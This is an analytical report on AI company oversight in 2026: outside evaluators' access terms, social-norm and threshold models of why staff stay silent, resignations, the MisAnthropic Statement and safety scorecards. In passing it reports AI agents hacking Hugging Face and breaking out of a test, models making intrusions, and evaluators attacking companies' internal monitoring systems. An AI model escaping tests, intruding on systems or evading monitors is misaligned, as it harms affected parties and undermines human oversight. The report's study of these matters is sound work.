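Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. Both companies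 feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, privileged legal documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

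Other evaluators got less access and freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, reviewed one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that require the company's approval before publication. Anthropic said that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This gave SecureBio an incentive to please the company it was reviewing, though it is sensible to try out a new partner before trusting it.

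The arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, raises a more ordinary conflict. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and since December 2025 it has run a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should do such work while having other significant business with the developer (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may well meet the letter of that requirement, but it still has an interest in protecting the partnership.

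OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four choices as credible but said the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

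Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. It objects that OpenAI approves the members of some of the teams, chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and gives each evaluator different terms. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so this critic also has a tie of sorts. The lawsuit does not make the article's main complaints less accurate, and anyone can check them against the published terms.

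OpenAI chooses both the evaluators and the staff they interview, so it could reject a known critic without saying why or put forward its most loyal employees. Even an honest evaluator might then write a favourable report from unrepresentative evidence. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done either. It could make the suspicion easier to dismiss by publishing the names of the evaluators it rejected or letting evaluators pick interviewees at random.

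Goodfire will use its own software to monitor OpenAI's training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. If the software becomes part of how OpenAI controls its models, Goodfire will be assessing a system it helped build and might want to sell elsewhere.

METR's record shows that evaluators with access to a company's systems can still publish unfavorable findings about it. Its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in March 2026 and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another three weeks attacking OpenAI's in October. They published new vulnerabilities both times. However, a company can fix a vulnerability and thank the person who found it, so reporting one tests an evaluator's independence less than judging the company's plans inadequate would.

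### Critics who have ties

Many people criticise developers despite a commercial tie, and some criticise the company that pays them. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic and has said in public that the company has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Developers don't always treat criticism as betrayal, either. When the advocate Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic's failings, Amodei replied that something would be wrong if companies of its size did not face harsh criticism "basically every day" (Zvi reprints the reply). Calvin does not work for Amodei, though, and staff may reasonably wonder whether their own criticism would be as welcome.

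In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune (2026)). The text, printed in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, criticises no particular developer. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it and both companies endorsed it, so an employee risked little by joining them. The statement is therefore weak evidence against the rule that commercial ties keep people quiet.

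Earlier statements had less support from company leaders and drew fewer current staff. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter did so anonymously (VentureBeat). Two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the many signatories of an October 2025 statement on advanced AI (SiliconANGLE (2025)). The comparison is loose because the three texts asked for different things and people had grown more worried by 2026, but it fits the idea that employees speak most freely when their employer agrees with them.

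Employees can face considerable pressure when their company disagrees with them. After OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, he wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account.

Critics who work for rival companies, such as Barak and Marks, who criticised xAI, have the opposite incentive, since their employers may gain when they speak. Companies can also profit from alarm about the whole industry. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be using their warnings to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight while preparing to sell shares. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for years. OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training of its most advanced models, which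 would be an expensive step to take for publicity.

A rival can also gain by calling a developer's safeguards too strict. Amodei complains that competitors win customers from Anthropic by advertising looser restrictions on biology questions, and that biologists joke about how much Anthropic's filters block. Anyone trying to allow for a critic's commercial interest therefore needs to know what the critic's employer sells and to whom, as well as whether it competes with the company being criticised.

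## When a norm of silence holds and when it breaks down

People with no commercial tie to a developer may still keep quiet about its safety because they expect their peers to disapprove. A norm of silence can survive even when most people who follow it would prefer to drop it, and then collapse within days. Something like this seemed to happen among AI researchers in September 2026, though the norm that collapsed was slightly different from the one against judging named developers.

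### Why people follow norms they dislike

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm through conditional preferences. People prefer to follow a norm if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they should follow it (a normative expectation). The normative expectation may be backed by a penalty for not following the norm.

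A researcher can stay silent about a developer's safety without believing that silence is right, because she sees nobody else naming companies and assumes her colleagues would find it unprofessional. If she learned that they would welcome her opinion, she might post it right away. But someone who thinks outsiders' verdicts are worthless would stay silent whatever their colleagues thought.

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. His *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) describes a person weighing the satisfaction of being honest against the damage to their reputation. The person also considers the effect on the outcome, but one more voice rarely changes much. Falsification can go beyond silence, as when a researcher who privately thinks a company is reckless praises its safety team in public.

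Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most of the others accept it. Suppose eight of ten researchers think a developer is reckless, but each of the eight believes that only one or two colleagues agree. Nobody speaks, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation that few agree. This is a reasonable mistake, because it is hard to tell whether colleagues are silent because they are afraid or because they have no concerns.

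Information can correct pluralistic ignorance, and an anonymous poll of the ten researchers might be enough. A poll would help much less if they already knew they agreed but expected the company to fire whoever said so first.

### One threshold out of a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how little it can take to get most members of a silent group to speak out. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to public criticism.

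Suppose each of 100 researchers has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must criticise a developer before they will. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If the one person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and the other 99 thresholds stayed the same, the person with a threshold of 0 would still speak, but nobody would join in. Everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to speak first.

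Let N(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. When x people have spoken, N(x) people are willing to speak, so criticism spreads as long as N(x) is greater than x and stops when the two are equal.

| Speakers so far | Willing to speak, original group | Willing to speak, altered group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (stops here) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 (never reached) |
| 3 | 4 | 4 (never reached) |

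The average threshold differs by only 0.01, so a survey of attitudes would find the two groups almost identical. An outsider who saw only their behaviour would think one group was fearless and the other intimidated. The last two rows also show that if a second person in the altered group spoke for any reason, the remaining 98 would follow.

A joint letter can fill that gap. Its organisers collect signatures in private and publish them together, so nobody has to be the second to speak. In the altered group, the person with threshold 0 and the two people with threshold 2 could all agree to sign a letter that will appear with three names. Each person with threshold 2 then has the two co-signatories they wanted, and everybody else joins afterwards.

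Kuran's account suggests where thresholds come from. Suppose that being the first critic would cost a researcher 50 points of reputation, that each earlier critic reduces the cost by one, and that being honest is worth 45 points to her. She will speak once five others have:

threshold = cost of going first − value of honesty = 50 − 45 = 5.

Her threshold would fall to 1 if a frightening accident raised the value of honesty to 49, or if a more relaxed norm lowered the penalty for speaking first to 46. Someone who saw only that she had started to speak could not tell which had happened, and the events of 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason.

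Thresholds can also rise. If everyone's threshold in the original group went up by one after all 100 had spoken, the most cautious person would see too few others speaking and stop. That would leave too few for the next most cautious person, and so on until the whole group was silent. Real groups are less fragile because their thresholds are less evenly spaced and nobody can unpublish a post that millions have read. People also care more about what a few close colleagues do than about how many strangers have spoken.

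### Tipping points in the laboratory

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large a minority has to be to overturn an established convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, pairs of group members looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't, so each group soon settled on one name.

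The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to push a different name and never give in. They made up about 15 to 35 percent of a group. Minorities of about 25 percent or more won over most of the others, and smaller ones failed.

Anthropic employs over 5,000 people, so a quarter of its staff would be more than 1,250. Far fewer than that have criticised it by name. But the 25 percent figure probably does not apply here. The experiment's participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and typing the wrong one cost them a few cents. A name was also useless unless their partner picked the same one, whereas a warning can be worth publishing even if nobody joins in.

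In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler had participants repeatedly choose between two options and pay a penalty when their choice did not match other people's. Over time the researchers changed the payoffs so that the established choice became worse for the group. Anyone who wanted to switch had to weigh the gain against the penalty for standing out.

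A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 percent of cases whether a group would abandon the harmful norm. Many groups kept the norm, even when members set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups switched when the researchers helped them reach a shared understanding of what they would gain. The first people to switch tended to be more willing to take risks and tended to dislike conformity more.

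The model did so well partly because the researchers knew the payoffs, having designed them. Nobody knows the thresholds of the staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Kuran thought preference falsification hides this information even from the people involved, so he expected some collapses to surprise everyone, as the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments did in 1989.

### The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

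The thirteen people who signed the "right to warn" letter in June 2024 asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

The signatories asked for permission to judge developers' safety publicly, without calling any developer unsafe. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including most of those who worked for a developer at the time. Of the seven who signed by name, only Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was working for one.

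Two weeks before the letter, OpenAI had released most of its former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, so contracts had become less of an obstacle for people who had left. Current staff still had to think about their managers and careers. Anonymous signatures also do little for a nervous colleague, who learns that somebody agrees but still has no example of a named person who spoke and kept their job. The letter did not lead to more and more people speaking out, and few current staff of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the October 2025 statement on advanced AI.

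### Coxon and the group chat

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026).

Some colleagues had evidently heard what Jacob Coxon said publicly before. According to a New York Times report that The Irish Times republished, one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and called this a good thing. Coxon described something similar among more senior people, writing that many executives and researchers choose sensible phrases for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately" (Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon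 and Evan Hubinger?*).

These remarks fit preference falsification better than pluralistic ignorance. The people in the chat already knew that they agreed, so they cannot have learned that from Coxon's resignation. They may have learned from it that a person could say such things in public and be taken seriously. Staff elsewhere may also have learned what Anthropic's employees thought. The evidence is a few messages from unnamed people, and "all" presumably meant the members of one chat, not the whole company.

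Several current employees then spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed on the same day that AI could kill all humans. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". On the Friday, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Hubinger and Kirsch spoke before the heads of the industry had made the subject respectable, as Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came out on the Saturday.

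But they agreed with Coxon's forecast more than with his verdict. Hubinger softened his remark about Anthropic's lack of a plan for superintelligence by adding that the company "is trying its best". He also said he thought the risk from current models was low. In The Irish Times's account, neither Steele nor Kirsch judged a particular company.

So the norm that broke down that week was mostly one against sounding alarmed. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation, said people had kept quiet because they feared seeming "too alarmist, too extreme", and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". A restraint norm, by contrast, discourages judging a named developer. The two norms probably support each other, because a person who finds it embarrassing to mention extinction is unlikely to accuse a company of risking it. But staff can start to voice alarm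 and still avoid judging named developers.

Talk inside the companies went further than the public posts. A dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google told the New York Times about discussions in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Two said people joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

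### Resignations and dismissals at OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. He had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, and was the lead writer of the GPT-6 Astra system card. In an essay partly reprinted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson admits that resigning with a warning has become "something of a cliché" and says he is joining "a parade of former colleagues" from OpenAI and its competitors.

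The admission fits the threshold model. By October, leaving a developer with a public warning was no longer very unusual, and New York Magazine had run a cover feature on people who had done it. Someone who would never have gone first could now follow others. Robinson's complaint also differed from Coxon's. According to Zvi, Robinson is not very worried about human extinction and objects to more ordinary failures of care. He thinks new rules will not be enough without a change in the companies' culture. When people begin to speak out for different reasons, that is some evidence that speaking out has become easier, and not only that one fear has grown.

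OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the same week. The three still dispute its claim that they broke its rules on sensitive information.

Their colleagues' willingness to speak, however, depends on what they believe about the dismissals. Employees learn to be careful with model designs and disappearing messages if they accept OpenAI's account, or that talking to outside safety groups can end a career if they don't. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would mean that the thresholds for speaking out rose inside OpenAI in the same weeks that resignations elsewhere were lowering them. Robinson's essay does not contradict him, because Robinson had already resigned and had no job to lose.

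### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026 a group of scientists, writers, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence overall verdict on Anthropic. The signatories accuse the company of trying to be the first to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, although the company itself warns that the result could "escape human control". They also accuse it of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", and call on people to oppose what they describe as a "reckless attempt to amass power" that the company justifies as serving everyone's good.

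The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but that it focuses on Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. The statement therefore does not claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or xAI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known sceptic of current AI methods, signed it and said his concerns were not limited to Anthropic (Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*).

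The organiser was the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the three charges in its announcement:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and dropped its promise to pause on its own.
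- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* identifies these as bills in California and New York.

Anthropic's documents support the first charge. Its filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps build the next. The prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so investors were told about both. The second charge is accurate too, except for the word "quietly", since Anthropic published the new policy and the press covered the missing pledge. The charge about the state bills is harder to check because it depends on what the company's lobbyists asked for.

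Even if all three are true, they concern the company's honesty and plans. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the letter accuses Anthropic over its stance and is not a technical test of its models. The signatories also don't say what a safe AI company would look like or whether one exists. They broke the no-names rule and the findings-only rule. They also broke the examination rule, because nobody examined the company from inside for the purpose.

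#### Who signed

The National counted at least 80 signatories at publication, and the website lists 92. They include the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart (economics) and Sheldon Glashow (physics), and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. The law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig also signed, as did the Fields Medal-winning mathematicians Peter Scholze, James Maynard and David Mumford. Other signatories include the novelists Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig and a former prime minister of Nepal.

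Many other signatories study or campaign on AI risk, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rumman Chowdhury, Connor Leahy and Holly Elmore. Several academics who research AI safety also signed, including Stephen Casper at Harvard and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded an opposing movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He signed too, as did Émile Torres, one of that movement's fiercest critics.

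Hendrycks presented this range as a strength, saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" else, but Dellinger thought the text was vague enough for almost anyone to sign. He noted that Verdon has shown little interest in slowing AI for safety's sake and worries that Anthropic will impose safety requirements on everyone else. Verdon and Torres can hardly mean the same thing by "not a safe AI company".

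The people on the list also vary in relevant expertise. About a dozen of the 92 are mathematicians and several more are philosophers. They are entitled to a view, but a Fields Medal is little evidence that someone can judge whether a company's safety policy is adequate. Commercial interests may also matter. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, though he left in August 2025, and Hendrycks was advising xAI when he defended it that summer. xAI's owner, SpaceX, now rents a data centre to Anthropic, so it is unclear whether people with ties to xAI gain or lose when Anthropic suffers.

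#### Timing and Anthropic's response

The statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, after a sale that Mint puts at $81.3 billion. The signatories said they were speaking "in light of its public offering", and Tegmark urged potential investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". On 19 November, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

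Investors did not seem deterred at first. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, though it later slipped towards $1 trillion. Nothing links that fall to the statement.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Ten days after the statement, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. This general defence appeared in an article about the company's culture and did not address the three charges. Amodei had given a more detailed defence in October, before the statement, saying that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and had turned away companies under Chinese control (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*). If he described them correctly, those decisions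 were costly, and a fair verdict on the company would have to weigh them against the dropped pledge.

#### Who declined

Nathan Lambert, who founded Trillium Labs and advocates openly released models, refused to sign the statement because he found it "too strong for my taste", though he agreed that Anthropic is "power seeking" and fails to acknowledge the risks it creates. He objected to the form of the verdict, which makes him a rare public example of someone who keeps part of the restraint norm because he believes in it.

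News summaries also reported that some groups had refused to sign because they feared for their ties to Anthropic. The claim comes from a post by Hendrycks, which Dellinger quotes. Hendrycks wrote that "numerous AI safety groups" had told him privately that they agreed with the statement but felt "unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding". He added that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable".

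If Hendrycks is right, this is a clear case of preference falsification. But he named no group and gave no number, and as the organiser he would prefer people to attribute refusals to fear rather than disagreement. The groups also had a motive to misstate their reasons, since "we agree but can't risk signing" is a kinder answer to a colleague than "we think your statement is unfair". An anonymous survey could show how many actually agreed. For now, the claim is plausible because funding and access do affect what safety groups publish, but his account is the only evidence for it.

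### Why people spoke

A weaker norm is only one of several things that could have produced the resignations, the posts and the statement.

Alarming incidents best explain why the silence broke in September. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and about a week later Anthropic reported intrusions by its own models. Nine people told the New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered to discuss what to do, and that many had agreed the industry was moving too fast. Coxon said such incidents had added to his fears, although he called his decision "mostly a gradual emotional thing". He resigned several weeks after the disclosures, which is what one would expect if many people had become more willing to speak but nobody wanted to go first.

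The share listings explain the date of the MisAnthropic Statement, whose authors chose the day because of them. They do less to explain the September discussion, which employees of Google and Meta also joined, though both companies have been public for years. A listing also gives staff reasons both to speak and to stay silent. Journalists and investors pay attention to warnings, but employees who hold shares could lose money if the price falls. Coxon avoided any suspicion of a financial motive by pledging to donate his equity, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*.

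Organised campaigning matters in a similar way. CAIS wrote to potential signatories, collected their names and published them together, so nobody had to go first. Within Anthropic and its rivals, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff set out to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the group two days after Coxon resigned. The organisers were evidently at work before then, but nothing suggests that they arranged his departure.

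Anthropic's own conduct is another possible explanation, even if nobody became more willing to criticise. People who had spared Anthropic because they trusted it may have stopped trusting it. The company dropped its pause pledge in February, and in the autumn it circulated a draft federal bill that many safety advocates disliked. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, responded that the draft had gone to a small number of congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Zvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this response dealt with details and missed the central problem.

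Some critics had never held back from judging Anthropic publicly. By December 2025, a forum post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* had argued that the company's governance was weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. By June 2026, Elmore had called it perhaps "the most insidious AI company" in *Anthropic delenda est*. These critics were campaigners and outsiders, like most signatories of the November statement, many of whom had probably never followed a norm of silence. The statement is therefore poor evidence that researchers abandoned one.

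There is some direct evidence that the norm has changed. An Anthropic employee called Coxon's public criticism "a good thing", though colleagues might have been expected to resent it. Hubinger publicly disputed the idea that his employer had the situation under control, and Robinson's joke about clichés suggests that resigning in protest no longer surprises anyone. But norm erosion means a lasting fall in compliance or disapproval, and the end of November came less than three months after Coxon's posts. A better test would be whether employees keep naming companies when there has been no recent accident and no share sale is coming. If they did, a changed norm would be the most likely reason.

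The evidence so far suggests that the incidents explain most of the alarm in September, and the listing and the campaigners most of what happened in November. The norm against sounding frightened has clearly weakened, but it is much less certain that the restraint norm has among people who work for developers.

### What current staff still leave unsaid

None of the 92 people on the MisAnthropic website lists a current job at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research. The organisers may not have asked people who work there, and evaluators have good reason not to sign verdicts on companies they will have to examine. But if the norm of restraint had collapsed among the people closest to the models, at least a few of them would probably be listed.

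Insiders' harshest judgements still reach the public through someone else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler gave his name, but those researchers stayed anonymous, as did the dozen employees who described the September discussions to the New York Times.

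Those who did speak by name in the autumn of 2026 differed in whom they were willing to judge.

| Speaker | Position at the time | Whom the remarks judged |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Had just resigned from Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Robinson | Had just resigned from OpenAI | OpenAI and its competitors together |
| Adler | Formerly at OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Hubinger | Employee of Anthropic | Anthropic, with some praise |
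| Steele | Employee of OpenAI | AI companies in general |
| Kirsch | Employee of Google DeepMind | No company |

No current employee in the table criticised a rival by name, but press reports are a small and uneven sample. A systematic count of employees' posts might well find exceptions, like the earlier criticism of xAI in July 2025. Criticising xAI was also easier, because anyone could see that a system card was missing.

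Company leaders also avoided naming their targets in November. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, objected to a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman said that losing all control in return for a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* treats both remarks as part of a dispute with Amodei. He responded by criticising "some AI CEOs", also unnamed, who he said repeat slogans but do nothing different in their products. Elon Musk is an exception, having called Anthropic evil and misanthropic.

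Current staff thus seem to speak much more freely about the whole industry than about a competitor. A warning about the whole industry sounds sincere because it includes the speaker's own employer, and after Amodei's essay it also matched what several chief executives were saying. When staff warn about one rival, people may suspect a competitive motive, as Barak recognized in his first sentence about Grok. They may also offend a company where they will later want to work.

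## Rules that permit naming under conditions

Some rules let researchers name a developer if they follow a procedure, such as grading all companies on the same criteria or showing the company the criticism before publishing it. Each procedure addresses some of the concerns behind the norm of restraint, but few have anyone to enforce them.

### Grading all companies on the same criteria

The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded nine companies in July 2026. The Institute produces it in five steps.

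1. It chooses what to assess. In 2026 it used 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (whether the company could keep control of far more capable AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing.
2. It gathers evidence on each company, including policies, model cards, research papers, news reports and test results. The evidence for this edition stopped on 3 June 2026.
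3. It sends the companies a survey about matters they seldom publish, such as whistleblower protection and outside testing.
4. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company in each domain, giving written reasons and advice. They apply an absolute standard, so all nine companies could fail, and they choose their own weights.
5. It averages the experts' grades into a score and converts the score into a letter. It keeps each expert's own grades confidential.

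The Future of Life Institute counts an A as 4.0 points, a B as 3.0 and so on, and a plus or minus changes the score by 0.3. The last column below comes from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, which names the four companies that did not answer the survey.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
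| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The four companies that ignored the survey ranked in the last four places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. Careless companies may also be bad at answering surveys, or companies may lose marks for good practices they never disclosed, but the scores can't show which explanation is right.

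A scorecard addresses the complaint that critics single out one company, because every company faces the same questions. It also reduces concern about competitors' motives, since none of the seven experts is listed as working for a developer. The written advice also shows each company what would raise its grade. The panel told Anthropic to reverse its retreat from its pause commitments and criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

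Thin evidence is still a concern because the experts see mostly what companies publish. A company that documents its safety work well may therefore outscore one that does more of it. This edition ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its wide range of tests. It used only evidence from before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face that July.

Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. If the six domains count equally, one expert who raises one company's grade in one domain by a third of a letter adds

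0.3 / (7 × 6) ≈ 0.007

to its score. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, so about three such changes among its 42 grades would have given it the same letter as Anthropic. OpenAI had received a C+ in December 2025, and its fall to a C may mean very little. The gap of 0.38 points between the two companies is more informative than their letters.

A different objection, from Axios, is that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk. Several of its experts, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share its concerns. This probably affects how low the grades are more than how the companies rank. An expert who thought human extinction very unlikely would have little reason to fail six companies for lacking a plan to prevent it, but might still rank Anthropic above Mistral. In 2025 SaferAI rated the risk management of 12 companies and also put Anthropic first and OpenAI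 second, as the Future of Life Institute pointed out in its newsletter. SaferAI also works on AI safety, so its agreement is weaker support than a sceptic's would be.

Confidential grades make the objection harder to answer. A score of 2.0 could mean that all seven experts gave a C or that they disagreed widely. The Institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without revealing who gave them. It could also add one or two panellists who doubt the extreme risks, so that readers could see how much difference that made.

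Mistral came last and complained that the index penalises open models, which customers can download and modify. It told Axios that its customers build in the safety controls they need. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* adds that three Chinese developers of open models also ranked in the lower half. Mistral has a point about current harms, because testing its model alone leaves out any controls that customers add. But the panel mainly advised Mistral to publish a safety framework and explain who makes its safety decisions, and a company that releases open models can do both.

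Nobody can make a company act on its grade. The Institute says it relies on "reputational pressure", and companies do seem to notice. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. Its effect on their conduct is less clear. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause while the Institute was grading them. Anthropic's score barely changed from the 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and xAI's fell from 1.23 to 0.65, though the indicators have changed since then.

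A scorecard can avoid most of these problems by measuring less. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced an index that scores models on whether they refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of Artificial Analysis' own, which uses common tricks to get round refusals. The index doesn't require a panel to decide whether a plan is adequate. But a developer could score well while breaking every promise it had made, because the index tests only the developer's models and not its conduct.

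### Sending criticism to its target first

On effective altruism forums, where people often criticise charities and AI organisations by name, critics customarily send the organisation a draft before posting. The organisation can then correct mistakes and prepare a reply to appear at about the same time as the criticism.

The custom of showing an organisation a critical post before publishing it mainly guards against damage from wrong verdicts. An error is easy to fix in a draft and much harder to fix after thousands of people have read it. The critic may still be biased or know too little, though a good reply can expose both problems. Commenters enforce the custom informally. They may ask whether the organisation saw the post in advance and think less of a critic who says no.

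A duty to give notice is harder to defend. Nobody expects people to send a company their praise in advance, so the duty would make criticism slower and more laborious than praise. A volunteer who has spent a weekend testing a chatbot may decide not to spend a week corresponding with its maker. A large company could use the notice period to prepare its publicity, contact the critic's employer or threaten to sue. An employee who wants to publish anonymously would have to risk exposure before anyone else had read the warning.

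A developer's reply can change a report's tone as well as its factual claims. OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face investigation affected the report's tone, and readers cannot compare the two versions to see whether that made it fairer.

A duty to notify companies before publishing would also need a time limit. If critics had to wait for a reply, any company could block publication by not answering. Tegmark told AFP that the Institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about its survey and got no response.

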